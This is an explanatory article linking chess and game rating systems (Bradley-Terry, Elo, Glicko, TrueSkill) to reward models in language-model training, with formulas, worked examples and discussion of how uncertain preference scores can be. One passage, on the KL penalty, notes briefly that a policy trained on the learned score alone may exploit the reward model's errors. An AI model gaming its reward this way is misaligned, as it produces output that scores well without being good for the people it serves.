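# What Game Rating Systems Teach About Uncertainty in Learned Preference Scores

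## What does a rating measure, and what about it can be uncertain?

A rating system turns a record of wins and losses into one number per competitor, and the difference between two competitors' numbers predicts who will win a match between them. The best-known example is the Elo system, which the physicist Arpad Elo devised for chess. The later systems Glicko and TrueSkill also track how much evidence supports each number. AI developers use almost the same arithmetic in training language models. They ask people, or another AI model, which of two responses from a language model is better, and use the answers to train a second network, the reward model, which gives any response a numerical score. Then they train the language model to produce responses with high scores.

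Designers of game rating systems have had decades to work out how to handle a player with three recorded games rather than three hundred. A standard reward model outputs a single score with no error bar, whether its training data contained thousands of similar responses or none. How much reward modeling can borrow from rating systems depends on what the number means in each field and what about it can be uncertain.

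### One number per item

Suppose Ana has beaten Ben in 30 of their 40 chess games, Ben has beaten Cara in 20 of their 30, and no game was a draw. Ana and Cara have never played each other. We can give Ana a strength of 6, Ben 2 and Cara 1, and define a player's chance of winning as their own strength divided by the sum of both players' strengths. Ana's chance against Ben is then 6/8, or 75%, and Ben's chance against Cara is 2/3, which matches both records. The same rule predicts that Ana would beat Cara in six games out of seven.

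This rule is the Bradley-Terry model. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published it in 1952, though the mathematician Ernst Zermelo had worked it out for chess in the 1920s, as Hamilton, Tawn and Firth recount in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (2023). Most users work with the logarithm of strength, written here as the score $r$. Ana's score is then 1.79, Ben's 0.69 and Cara's 0, and the model becomes

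$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \sigma(r_i - r_j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_i - r_j)}}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. Its input is the gap, the difference between the two scores. Ana's gap over Ben is 1.10, and $\sigma(1.10)$ is 75%.

The forecast for Ana against Cara depends on the assumption that odds multiply. Ana is a 3 to 1 favorite over Ben, and Ben is a 2 to 1 favorite over Cara, so Ana must be a 6 to 1 favorite over Cara. Hamilton and colleagues reproduce a 1955 argument by the statistician I. J. Good that this assumption alone leads to the Bradley-Terry formula. The assumption is strong, and real players and judges can violate it.

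The psychologist L. L. Thurstone proposed a close relative of the Bradley-Terry model in 1927. In chess terms, each player's performance in a game is a random draw from a bell curve centred on that player's strength, and the higher draw wins. If both bell curves have standard deviation $s$, then $i$ beats $j$ with probability $\Phi\big((r_i - r_j)/(s\sqrt{2})\big)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal curve. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) points out that replacing the bell curve with a Gumbel distribution, which is somewhat lopsided, gives exactly the Bradley-Terry model. Hamilton and colleagues report that the two fitted models are usually very similar, and with suitably matched scales their win-probability curves stay within about one percentage point of each other.

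Both models use only the differences between players' scores, so game results can determine only those differences. Adding 100 to every player's score leaves every prediction unchanged. More games therefore can't determine which set of scores is right, and whoever runs the system has to choose a zero by convention.

### Responses as players

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues applied this model to machine learning. People watched pairs of one- to two-second video clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game and picked the better clip, and the researchers fitted a reward function to the picks. They noted that a difference in predicted reward estimates the chance that a person chooses one clip over the other, just as a difference in Elo points estimates the chance that one chess player defeats another. *Fine-Tuning Language Models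 from Human Preferences* (2019) applied the approach to text, and the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a Bradley-Terry fit as the canonical implementation of a reward model.

For a language model the procedure starts with a prompt $x$ and two responses to it. A labeller marks the better response, $y^+$, and the other becomes $y^-$. The reward model is usually itself a language model, with a final layer that outputs one number, $r(x, y)$. Training adjusts its weights to lower the logistic loss:

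$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x, y^+) - r(x, y^-)\big)$$

The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model assigned to the labeller's choice. It is 0.31 if the preferred response scores 1 higher than the other, 0.69 if the two score the same, and 1.31 if the preferred response scores 1 lower.

Ana's rating is an entry in a table, estimated from games. A network computes a response's score from its text. The score therefore depends partly on comparisons between other, quite different responses, and even a response that no labeller has seen gets one.

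Labellers sometimes rank more than two responses at once. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the OpenAI paper that introduced InstructGPT, they ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt. A ranking of nine yields 36 comparisons, but these are far from independent. When the researchers shuffled all the comparisons together, the reward model overfit in a single pass through the data. They fixed this by processing all the comparisons from each prompt as a unit.

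The last step trains the policy, the language model whose behaviour the developers want to improve. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) gives the quantity that the policy should maximise:

$$R(x, y) = r(x, y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}$$

Here $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the policy produces response $y$, and $\pi_0$ is the same probability under the starting model. The second term is a penalty that, averaged over the policy's responses, equals $\beta$ times the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The 2020 paper uses the penalty to keep the policy from collapsing onto one kind of output and to keep its responses similar to those the reward model was trained on. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still gives the same objective, and warns that a policy trained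 on the learned score alone may exploit the reward model's errors. The penalty is thus a crude allowance for uncertainty in the learned score, but it measures distance from the starting model and doesn't estimate how wrong any particular score might be.

The conversion between reward scores and chess ratings is exact. Elo's formula for the chance of winning is $1/(1 + 10^{-D/400})$, where $D$ is the difference in Elo points. It matches the logistic formula when $D = (400/\ln 10) \times \text{gap}$, where $400/\ln 10$ is about 174. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) uses this figure to convert scores from Anthropic's reward models, which it calls preference models, into Elo points.

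| Gap in reward score | Gap in Elo points | Chance that the higher-scored side wins |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 87 | 62% |
| 1 | 174 | 73% |
| 2 | 347 | 88% |
| 3 | 521 | 95% |

Bai and colleagues tested how well the logistic formula describes people's actual choices. For reward models trained only on helpfulness data, the rate at which crowdworkers preferred the higher-scored response followed the logistic curve closely. For models trained on a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness data, crowdworkers preferred the higher-scored response slightly more often than the curve predicted. This test used responses like those in the training data. They also found that the scores became less reliable as policy training pushed them higher.

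Learned preference scores have a separate arbitrary zero for each prompt, because labellers in the standard set-up compare responses to the same prompt. Developers usually set the overall zero by convention. The InstructGPT researchers, for example, shifted the scores so that responses written by their labellers averaged 0. This moves every prompt's scores by the same amount, so the differences between the prompts' zeros remain. A response scoring 4 on one prompt is not necessarily better than a response scoring 2 on another.

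Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, measured the effect of these constants. They took 378 prompts with four human-rated responses each and kept the 30% of responses with the highest reward scores. Depending on the reward model, the kept responses had an average helpfulness of 3.20 to 3.33 on a scale from 0 to 4, compared with 2.83 for a random selection. They then adjusted each score by subtracting the average score of separate reference responses to the same prompt. This doesn't change the rankings within a prompt, but the average helpfulness of the top 30% fell by 0.07 to 0.33 points across the six main reward models. For the three trained on pairwise preferences, it fell by at least 0.15. So the raw scores held some information about quality across prompts, even though the pairwise loss doesn't train models to include it.

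### Noise, ignorance and change

"Uncertain" can mean several things when applied to a rating. One is outcome noise, the randomness that would remain in a single comparison even if both scores were known exactly. Ben wins a quarter of his games against Ana, but someone who knew both players perfectly could not predict which games he would win.

A prompt might ask for an explanation of vaccines for a six-year-old. Labellers might split 60 to 40 between a short response that uses a story about castle guards and a longer, more accurate one. Such splits are common. The InstructGPT labellers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. If every pair were equally hard and labellers chose independently, that rate would mean that 84% of labellers favoured the same response in each pair, a score gap of about 1.6. Bai and colleagues found that Anthropic's researchers and their crowdworkers agreed only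 about 63% of the time.

Some of this noise is random only given the information the reward model has. Sun and colleagues derive the Bradley-Terry model from annotators who each judge consistently but have different biases. Under that reading, the same labeller would give the same answer tomorrow, and the randomness comes from which labeller gets the task. Slips of attention are different because they do not become rarer as the gap in scores grows. Christiano and colleagues accounted for them by assuming a 10% chance that a person answers at random, which keeps the predicted probability from exceeding 95%, however large the gap.

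Estimate uncertainty is doubt about the score itself, and it shrinks as relevant comparisons accumulate. Ana won 30 of 40 games against Ben, which gives an estimated rating gap of 1.10 with a standard error of about 0.37. A standard 95% interval for her chance of winning runs from 59% to 86%. If she had won 3,000 of 4,000 games, the interval would run from 74% to 76%, but Ben would still win a quarter of the time, because more games don't make the result of any single game less random.

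In the vaccine example, suppose the prompt and both responses are in Welsh, and the reward model's training data contained no Welsh comparisons. The network still outputs two scores. Another million comparisons of English poems might do little to improve those scores, which is why the definition needs the word "relevant". *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of methods for attaching error bars to reward models, notes that the standard set-up ignores this kind of uncertainty because it produces only point predictions.

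Drift is real change in what is being scored, and it makes old evidence less informative. Ben spends a winter with a coach and returns a stronger player. His 30 losses to Ana are still an accurate record of how he played before. The text of a written response stays the same, but the standard people judge it by can change. The castle story may look thin to labellers who have since become used to better explanations. Bai and colleagues suspected a similar shift when the Elo differences between their models were smaller than in an earlier experiment. Besides a change in how they sampled responses, they mention a different mix of crowdworkers and higher expectations among people who had mostly been talking to better models.

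### When one number is the wrong model

All of this assumes that each item has a single score. An error bar around that score doesn't account for the possibility that no such score exists. For example, three players' styles might clash so that the first beats the second 70% of the time, the second beats the third 70%, and the third beats the first 70%. If all pairs play equally often, the best Bradley-Terry fit gives all three the same score and predicts 50% for every game. After a million games, the error bars would be close to zero, but every prediction would still be off by 20 percentage points.

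Fitted scores can contradict people's pairwise preferences even when those preferences contain no cycle. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) gives an example with three items and equally many comparisons of each pair. In one version, 52.5% of choices favour A over B, 52.5% favour A over C, and 62% favour B over C. The best-fitting scores are about 0.27 for A, 0.33 for B and 0 for C. B ranks first, even though people prefer A in both of its pairings, because B's larger margin over C raises its score. Numbers like these could arise if B's advantage over C is easy to notice and A's is easy to miss.

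If labellers had mostly compared A with B, the fit would have put A first. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) proves more generally that when the Bradley-Terry model cannot capture people's preferences perfectly, the best-fitting reward depends on which responses were compared. Two teams sampling the same population could therefore arrive at different scores, even with unlimited labels and no mistakes in the fitting.

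A milder misfit is that standard reward models assume the same amount of noise for every response, although some prompts are much harder to judge than others. Sun makes this point in *Supervised Fine-Tuning as Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) and compares it to using a single rating system for chess, Go and poker. A small gap between two scores may therefore mean that the responses are close in quality, or that they differ in a way judges find hard to see.

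How much this matters depends on how the scores are used. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* calls the model a useful approximation that often works well, and Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model only needs to put responses in the right order, so errors in the exact probabilities are tolerable. That argument covers the uneven noise as long as the order stays correct, but not the A and B example, where the order is wrong. It also offers little help with error bars, which depend on the size of the gaps between scores.

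### What a prediction of 50% can mean

Suppose two club players have met 1,600 times and won 800 games each. Their estimated rating gap is zero, with a standard error of 0.05 in log-odds, or about 9 Elo points, so the forecast for their next game is 50%. Two strangers then join the club, and nobody has seen either of them play. The forecast for their first game is also 50%, but only because nothing is known about them, whereas the club players' record is evidence that they are equally strong. One more game would hardly change the estimate for the club players, while it would be the only evidence about the strangers.

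A reward model that gives two responses the same score predicts a 50% chance that either one is preferred, whether the scores are precise or very uncertain. *RewardUQ* distinguishes these cases by putting an interval around each score and calculating the lowest and highest preference probabilities the intervals allow. If both responses score 2 and each score could be off by 0.1, the probability lies between 45% and 55%. If each could be off by 1.5, it lies between 5% and 95%.

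Labellers can often distinguish two equally good options from two they cannot compare, but that information does not always reach the reward model. Christiano and colleagues let people answer that two clips were equally good or that they could not compare them. They recorded the first answer as an even split and left the second out of the data. Bai and colleagues kept a comparison only if the crowdworker had expressed more than the weakest available preference, so their reward models learned from data without ties.

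## How do Elo and Glicko decide how far one result should move a rating?

The first game between the two strangers should change their ratings a lot, while the 1,601st game between the two club players should change theirs hardly at all. Basic Elo changes all four players' ratings by the same amount. Glicko, which the statistician Mark Glickman invented in the mid-1990s, calculates the amount from how much evidence already supports each rating.

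### Elo's update is a gradient step

After each game, Elo compares the result with the forecast and moves the rating by a fraction of the difference:

$$R' = R + K(S - E)$$

Here $S$ is the player's result (1 for a win, 0.5 for a draw, 0 for a loss), $E$ is the result the current ratings predict, and $K$ scales the rating change. Ana is rated 191 Elo points above Ben, so her $E$ is 0.75. If $K$ is 20, Ana gains 5 points by winning and drops 15 by losing, and Ben's rating moves the same distance the other way. Since Ana wins three games in four, the gains and losses cancel over time. If their ratings were too close together, Ana would win more often than predicted and the ratings would move apart.

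Reward models learn from the same signal. If $p$ is the actual winner's predicted probability of winning, based on the ratings, the slope of the logistic loss is $-(1-p)$ with respect to the winner's score and $+(1-p)$ with respect to the loser's. A gradient descent step with learning rate $\eta$ raises the winner's score and lowers the loser's by $\eta(1-p)$. This is Elo's rule with $K = 174\eta$, so a $K$ of 32 corresponds to a learning rate of about 0.18 on the log-odds scale.

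*Understanding and Pushing the Limits of the Elo Rating Algorithm* (2019) explains how an Elo update differs from fitting the Bradley-Terry model to a full set of results. A full fit goes through all the games repeatedly until the scores stop changing. Elo takes one step from the current ratings, using only the latest game, and no longer needs that game's result once the ratings are updated.

The shortcut doesn't need the Bradley-Terry model to be true. In *Is Elo Rating Reliable?*, Tang, Wang and Jin (2025) statistically rejected the model on all eight data sets they tested, including chess and tennis. But they point out that, with a suitable step size, gradient descent's average prediction loss still approaches that of the best fixed set of ratings chosen with hindsight, even if the players change. This guarantee only becomes useful after many games, so it offers little assurance about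 a player who has played only three.

Elo's original version used Thurstone's bell curve, and *Simplified Kalman filter for online rating* (2021) shows that with this curve the update rule isn't quite a gradient step. The international chess federation, FIDE, still uses a table based on a bell curve in its rating regulations (2023). The table gives a player with a 400-point advantage an expected score of 0.92, where the logistic formula gives 0.91. If the two rules are scaled to take the same step for an even game, an exact gradient step at a 400-point gap would be about a quarter larger than the one FIDE's players receive.

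### What K trades away

The derivation does not determine the value of $K$. *Modelling Competitive Sports* (2017) calls it an arbitrary constant, usually set by hand, and suggests testing different values on held-out games instead. *An Analysis of Elo Rating Systems via Markov Chains* (2024) describes Elo as stochastic gradient descent with a fixed step size. Because the step size is fixed, the thousandth game can move a rating as much as the first, so the rating never settles.

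Suppose a player's strength never changes, all their opponents are equally strong and correctly rated, and the system updates after every game. On average, each game removes about $K/695$ of the rating's error, but the random result also moves the rating up or down by about $K/2$ points.

| K | Games needed to halve an error | Permanent scatter around true strength (standard deviation, Elo points) |
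|---|---|---|
| 10 | 48 | 30 |
| 20 | 24 | 42 |
| 32 | 15 | 53 |
| 40 | 12 | 60 |

No single value of $K$ suits both newcomers and established players. A newcomer whose rating is 300 points too low needs a large $K$, but the same $K$ would make an established player's rating fluctuate by 50 or 60 points even when their skill hasn't changed.

The obvious remedy is to lower $K$ as a player accumulates games. How much this improves predictions depends on the game. In *Empirical parameterization of the Elo Rating System*, Maitra, Banerjee and colleagues (2025) tried several schedules on 4.6 million online games of Ludo, a board game with dice. They scored the predicted winners with F1, a measure of classification accuracy from 0 to 1. A $K$ of 60 for the first five games, 30 for the next five and 16 afterwards scored 0.554, while a constant 30 scored 0.548. Halving every number in the schedule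 gave 0.554 again. The data came from the first months of a newly released game in which luck matters a lot, so choosing $K$ carefully may improve predictions more in chess. F1 also checks only whether the predicted winner won and ignores how confident the prediction was.

### Chess federations' patches

FIDE's rules vary $K$ with experience, strength and age:

| Player | K |
|---|---|
| New to the rating list, until they have completed events with at least 30 games | 40 |
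| Under 18 (until the end of the year they turn 18), while rated below 2300 | 40 |
| Others who have never reached 2400 | 20 |
| Anyone whose published rating has ever reached 2400 | 10 |

The 30-game rule deals with uncertainty in the rating, and the rule for juniors deals mostly with drift in skill, since young players can improve quickly. FIDE doesn't publish a newcomer's rating until they have played five games against rated opponents, and it uses a separate formula to calculate the starting value.

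These categories are crude substitutes for a measure of doubt. A grandmaster who returns after ten years away still has a $K$ of 10, although their current strength is uncertain. $K$ also doesn't depend on how reliable the opponent's rating is. If a 12-year-old with a $K$ of 40 beats an equally rated adult with a $K$ of 20, the child gains 20 points and the adult loses 10. The adult's loss is the same whether the child's rating is based on five games or 500.

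FIDE adds up a player's results over a month and measures them all against the rating at the start of the month, so a player on a winning run keeps gaining points as if their rating had not risen. To limit this, FIDE lowers $K$ enough to keep $K$ times the number of games from exceeding 700. For example, a player with a $K$ of 40 who plays 20 games in the month has it lowered to 35.

The other rule treats any rating difference above 400 points as exactly 400. At a $K$ of 10, a much stronger player therefore gains at least 0.8 points per win, even against an opponent rated 700 points lower, where FIDE's table would otherwise give 0.1. In October 2025 FIDE abolished the rule for players rated 2650 and above, about 70 grandmasters.

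The Free Internet Chess Server (FICS) once used one formula for "provisional" players, who had played fewer than 20 games, and another for "established" players. According to *Vek-splanation of the Glicko Ratings System*, a FICS help page that Glickman corrected, Glicko replaced both with a single formula. A player's uncertainty now falls gradually with each game instead of all at once at the twentieth.

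### Deriving Glicko

Glicko stores two numbers per player, a rating $r$ and a rating deviation, RD. They describe a bell curve of plausible strengths, centred on $r$ with standard deviation RD. This curve is the prior for the next rating period, which might be a month. About 95% of the curve lies within two RDs of the rating, so a player at 1850 with an RD of 50 probably has a true strength between 1750 and 1950.

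The ideal update would apply Bayes' rule to every player at once. Glickman's 1999 paper, *Parameter estimation in large dynamic paired comparison experiments*, instead uses a two-step method that handles one player at a time, which takes less computation but loses some information.

The first is to get rid of the opponents' unknown strengths. If opponent $j$'s strength were exactly $\theta_j$, a player of strength $\theta$ would win with probability $\sigma(q(\theta - \theta_j))$, where $q = \ln 10/400 \approx 0.00576$ converts Elo points to log-odds. Nobody knows $\theta_j$, so Glicko averages this probability over the bell curve for the opponent. The average has no exact formula, but a flatter logistic curve comes close:

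$$\int \sigma\big(q(\theta - \theta_j)\big)\, N(\theta_j \mid r_j, RD_j^2)\, d\theta_j \;\approx\; \sigma\big(g(RD_j)\, q\,(\theta - r_j)\big)$$

$$g(RD_j) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + 3q^2 RD_j^2/\pi^2}}$$

The logistic curve is equivalent to adding random noise to each game with a standard deviation of $\pi/(\sqrt{3}\,q)$, or about 315 Elo points. Uncertainty about the opponent's rating is independent of this noise, so their variances add, and $g$ is 315 divided by the combined standard deviation, $\sqrt{315^2 + RD_j^2}$. It is 0.995 for an opponent with an RD of 30, 0.953 for an RD of 100, and 0.669 for an RD of 350, the usual value for a newcomer.

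The averaging uses each opponent's rating and uncertainty from before the period began and ignores the results of their other games in that period. Glickman (2025), in *Rating competitors in games with strength-dependent tie probabilities*, defends the same simplification in a newer system. It loses little if the opponents' ratings are already well established and they play relatively few games in the period. It is less suitable for a month of games among newcomers, whose ratings are not yet well established.

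The second step combines the player's own prior with the flattened curves for all the games. The exact result isn't a bell curve, so Glicko replaces it with one. It takes the slope and curvature of the log-probability at the old rating and makes a single step of Newton's method, a standard way of finding a peak. This gives the Glicko update:

$$r' = r + \frac{q}{1/RD^2 + 1/d^2} \sum_j g(RD_j)\,(s_j - E_j)$$

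$$RD' = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1/RD^2 + 1/d^2}}$$

$$\frac{1}{d^2} = q^2 \sum_j g(RD_j)^2 E_j(1 - E_j)$$

In these formulas, $s_j$ is the result against opponent $j$, and $E_j = \sigma(g(RD_j)\,q\,(r - r_j))$ is the expected result. The factor $g(RD_j)$ moves $E_j$ closer to 0.5 when the opponent's rating is uncertain.

The quantity $d$ is the standard error the rating would have if this period's games were the only evidence, so $1/d^2$ measures how informative those games are. An even game is the most informative, because $E_j(1-E_j)$ peaks there at 0.25. It falls to 0.08 against an opponent 400 points away whose rating is well established, because the result was largely predictable. Glicko adds $1/d^2$ to the information in the prior, $1/RD^2$, and the new RD is one over the square root of the total.

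The fraction in front of the sum takes the place of $K$, and it equals $q$ times the new RD squared. A result therefore moves a player's rating much further when their RD is large than when it is small.

Elo is the special case in which every opponent's RD is zero, so $g$ is always 1, and the fraction is constant. A fixed $K$ can therefore be read as an assumption about how uncertain players' ratings are. Glicko would use a $K$ of 32 for a player whose RD after the games is 75. FIDE's values of 40, 20 and 10 correspond to RDs of 83, 59 and 42.

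The formula also makes a cap like FIDE's unnecessary, because $1/d^2$ grows as a player plays more games in one period, which shrinks the step per game. Against evenly matched opponents whose ratings are known exactly, $K$ times the number of games can never exceed $4/q$, which is 695. That is close to FIDE's limit of 700, for which FIDE gives no reason.

### A month of three games

In Glickman's standard example, a player rated 1500 with an RD of 200 beats an opponent rated 1400 with an RD of 30, then loses to one rated 1550 with an RD of 100 and one rated 1700 with an RD of 300. *Glicko Rating System* (2013), a programmer's walk-through, computes each step without rounding. The last column below shows how much each game contributed to the rating change.

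| Opponent (RD) | Result | $g$ | $E$ | $g(s - E)$ | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1400 (30) | Win | 0.995 | 0.639 | +0.359 | +47 |
| 1550 (100) | Loss | 0.953 | 0.432 | −0.412 | −54 |
| 1700 (300) | Loss | 0.724 | 0.303 | −0.219 | −29 |
| Total | | | | −0.272 | −36 |

The three games give $d^2 = 53{,}686$, so on their own they would determine the player's strength with a standard error of 232 points. The prior's standard error is 200. Combining them gives

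$$K = \frac{0.00576}{1/200^2 + 1/53{,}686} \approx 132, \qquad RD' \approx 151.4$$

and the new rating is $1500 - 132 \times 0.272 = 1464.1$. The 95% range narrows from 1100–1900 to about 1161–1767. It is still very wide, because three games are weak evidence.

Elo with a fixed $K$ of 32 would have moved the player from 1500 to 1490. Most of the difference from Glicko's result comes from the step size, which is four times as large in Glicko. If the player had started with an RD of 50 instead of 200, the implied $K$ would have been about 14, and the same three results would have lowered the rating by less than 4 points.

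The game against the 1700-rated opponent shows what $g$ does. The player's expected score is 0.24 under Elo but 0.30 under Glicko, because an opponent with an RD of 300 might easily be weaker than 1700. The higher expected score makes the loss count for more, while multiplying by $g$ makes it count for less. These effects nearly cancel, and the loss enters the sum as −0.22 instead of −0.24. A win would have entered as +0.50, compared with +0.76 against an opponent whose rating was known exactly, and would have gained the player 67 points instead of 95. The discount falls mostly on upsets, which is sensible because an upset against a poorly known opponent may only mean that the opponent's rating was wrong.

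So one player's gain needn't equal the other's loss. On the FICS help page, Glickman describes two players rated 1700, one returning after a break and one who plays constantly. If the returning player wins, their rating should rise a fair amount, because beating someone of well-measured strength is informative. The regular player's rating should barely fall. With RDs of 200 and 50, the formulas raise the returning player by 86 points and lower the regular player by 6. Most of that difference comes from the players' own RDs, since the regular player would have lost only 7 points even if the returning player's strength had been known exactly. FICS also sets a minimum $K$ of 16 so that nobody's rating can freeze completely, and under that rule the regular player would lose 8 points.

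### Why RD grows while a player is idle

With only the formulas above, RD could never increase, but Glickman's model also assumes that strength changes between periods. *Paired Comparison Models with Time-Varying Parameters* (Glickman, 1993) explained why before Glicko existed. Rating players on recent games alone throws away useful evidence, and counting all games equally gives old results too much weight. As a compromise, the model lets each player's true strength take a small random step between periods, so old evidence gradually loses value. The method is closely related to the Kalman filter, an engineering technique for tracking a moving object from noisy measurements.

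If the random step has standard deviation $c$, variances add, and after each period

$$RD_{new} = \sqrt{RD^2 + c^2}$$

up to a ceiling of 350. The rating itself stays put, since the step is as likely to be up as down. Suppose a federation decides that five years' absence should leave a player with an RD of 50 as uncertain as a newcomer. With monthly periods, $c^2$ must be $(350^2 - 50^2)/60 = 2{,}000$, so $c$ is about 45. The player's RD is then 67 after one idle month and 163 after a year. The returning grandmaster whose $K$ stays at 10 under FIDE's rules would move quickly under Glicko.

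Games shrink an active player's RD and time enlarges it until the two effects balance. With the same $c$ and evenly matched opponents with well-established ratings, someone who plays four games a month settles at an RD of about 83 after each month's games, which implies a $K$ of 39. Someone who plays 20 a month settles at 51, with a $K$ of 15. A fixed $K$ is therefore reasonable for a league whose members have all been playing equally often for some time, but poor for a website where people come and go.

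Accuracy isn't the only consideration in choosing $c$. When Glickman fitted the newer system to 392,658 games from the International Correspondence Chess Federation, the best predictions came from a random step of about 80 Elo points every three months. That setting would have put many strong players above 3000, and officials thought members wouldn't accept such ratings, so the federation adopted a step of 25 points. The smaller step makes ratings look steadier, but it assumes less drift than the game results suggest, so the RDs are smaller than the best-predicting setting would give.

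Glickman's later systems relax the assumption that everyone drifts at the same rate. Glicko-2 gives each player a separate volatility, and *Glicko-Boost* makes the growth in RD depend on the player's rating, since stronger players tend to be more stable.

### Are the intervals the right width?

Glicko uses several approximations, so its 95% intervals might not contain a player's true strength 95% of the time. In particular, they can be too narrow because Glicko calculates how informative a period's games were as if the player's old rating were correct.

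If a player rated 1500 has a true strength of 1700 and faces opponents with well-established ratings of 1500, the old rating makes these look like even games, with $E(1-E)$ equal to 0.25. At the player's true strength it is 0.18, so each game carries 27% less information than Glicko assumes, and the new RD comes out too small. If the player's RD was 200 beforehand, the new one is about 8% too small after 4 such games and 14% too small after 50. The gap grows because the prior, which is unaffected by the error, counts for less as games accumulate. The newer correspondence-chess system also measures information at the old rating. Glickman acknowledges that the updated rating might be better for this, but using the old one lets a computer calculate the new rating and its uncertainty in parallel.

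The model can also be wrong. Players may improve faster than $c$ allows, or have styles that a single number can't describe, and the intervals can then be much too narrow.

### The same two ideas for a learned score

Suppose a prompt asks for a cover letter. One response is a conventional letter like thousands in the reward model's training data, and the other is a comic strip script unlike anything in it. Both score 2, and a labeller prefers the comic strip. The logistic loss pushes the comic strip's score up and the letter's score down with equal force, as Elo would.

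If the scores came with standard deviations of 0.2 for the letter and 1.5 for the comic strip, Glicko's formulas would raise the comic strip's score by 0.72 and lower the letter's by 0.015. That seems closer to the sensible conclusion, which is that comic strips deserve higher scores than the model gave them and that the result adds little information about cover letters.

A reward model can't apply these formulas directly, because each training step changes weights used to score every response. How far any one score moves depends on how strongly those weights affect it. Developers commonly reduce the learning rate during training, as a federation lowers $K$ for experienced players, but the reduction applies to the whole network. By the end of training, the steps are small even for a type of response that has appeared only once in training, such as a comic strip.

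Scaling a reward model's updates by uncertainty requires an estimate of the uncertainty in its weights. The simplest case is a model whose last layer computes a weighted sum of features, $w \cdot \phi(x,y)$. If the training procedure keeps a covariance matrix $\Sigma$ for the weights $w$, the variance of a response's score is $\phi^\top \Sigma\, \phi$. This variance corresponds to RD squared in Glicko, and it is large for responses whose features were rare in the training comparisons. Multiplying each gradient by $\Sigma$ then makes the weights move furthest in the directions that the data constrain least.

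Glicko's other idea, discounting doubtful evidence, needs some extension for preference data, because $g$ covers only doubt about the opponent and the judge may be unreliable. Glicko-Boost, which Glickman built for a forecasting contest, offers a precedent. The contest supplied three sets of chess games, two of them possibly less relevant to the games to be predicted. Glickman multiplied $g$ by an extra weight for each of those two sets and chose the weights that gave the best predictions. One set got full weight and the other almost exactly half. A developer with labels from experts, crowdworkers and an AI judge could do the same, choosing the weights that best predict the experts' choices on comparisons held out of training.

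## What does TrueSkill add, and do error bars make predictions better?

Glicko was built for games between two players. For Xbox Live, its online service for console games, Microsoft also needed to rate people who played in teams of four or in eight-player free-for-alls. The ratings had to be usable after only a few games, so that newcomers could get suitable opponents. *TrueSkill* (Herbrich, Minka and Graepel, 2006) describes the system Microsoft built for this. TrueSkill stores a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$ for each player, much as Glicko stores a rating and an RD, and it models in more detail how skills produce a result.

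### From skills to a result

The model describes a game in five steps:

1. Each player has a skill, which nobody can observe directly. A bell curve with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ describes what the results so far imply about it.
2. In each game, a player's performance is a random draw from another bell curve, centred on their skill, with standard deviation $\beta$.
3. A team's performance is the sum of its members' performances.
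4. Teams finish in order of performance.
5. If two teams' performances differ by less than the draw margin $\varepsilon$, they tie.

With one player per team and no draws, TrueSkill's model is the same as Thurstone's from 1927. The draw margin, $\varepsilon$, depends on how often games in a given mode end in a draw. If equally skilled players draw 10% of their head-to-head games, $\varepsilon$ is 0.74 at Xbox Live's settings. A street race in the game Project Gotham Racing 3 can't end in a draw, so its margin is zero.

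Every player on Xbox Live started with a mean of 25. The other settings give outcome noise, estimate uncertainty and drift a parameter each:

| Parameter | Value on Xbox Live | What it measures | What happens as games accumulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\beta$ | 4.17 | Outcome noise | Stays the same |
| $\sigma$ | 8.33 for a newcomer | Estimate uncertainty | Shrinks |
| $\gamma$ | 0.083 per game | Drift | Stays the same, and keeps $\sigma$ above zero |

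For evenly matched players, one TrueSkill point equals about 47 Elo points, so a newcomer's $\sigma$ is about 390 Elo points, close to the 350 that Glicko usually assigns.

An early version had no drift, and some beta testers' ratings got stuck at low values while the players kept improving. Winn's *Allowing the skills to vary*, a chapter of an online textbook, reproduces the problem with a simulated player who improves in steps. Without drift, $\sigma$ kept shrinking, and the estimate fell far behind the player's true skill, with an error bar too narrow to include it. When the model allowed skill to change by a random step of 0.4 points between games, compared with performance noise of 5 points, the estimate followed the player much better.

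TrueSkill adds $\gamma^2$ to a player's variance before each game, however long the player has been away. A player's $\sigma$ is therefore the same after two years away as after two hours, whereas Glicko's RD would have grown. In a long run of even games between established players, the added variance and the new evidence balance at a $\sigma$ of about 0.8.

### The update after a win

Suppose two players meet and draws are impossible. TrueSkill first calculates the variance of the difference between their performances, and then the winner's lead before the game, measured in standard deviations of that difference:

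$$c^2 = 2\beta^2 + \sigma_w^2 + \sigma_l^2, \qquad t = \frac{\mu_w - \mu_l}{c}$$

The subscripts stand for winner and loser, and $\sigma$ is always a standard deviation here, not the logistic function. The forecast chance of this result was $\Phi(t)$. The update is

$$\mu_w' = \mu_w + \frac{\sigma_w^2}{c}\,v(t), \qquad \mu_l' = \mu_l - \frac{\sigma_l^2}{c}\,v(t)$$

$$\sigma_i'^2 = \sigma_i^2\left(1 - \frac{\sigma_i^2}{c^2}\,w(t)\right)$$

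$$v(t) = \frac{\varphi(t)}{\Phi(t)}, \qquad w(t) = v(t)\,\big(v(t) + t\big)$$

where $\varphi$ is the height of the standard bell curve. The function $v$ grows with the surprise. It is 0.80 after an even game, 0.06 if the winner led by two standard deviations, and 2.37 if the loser did.

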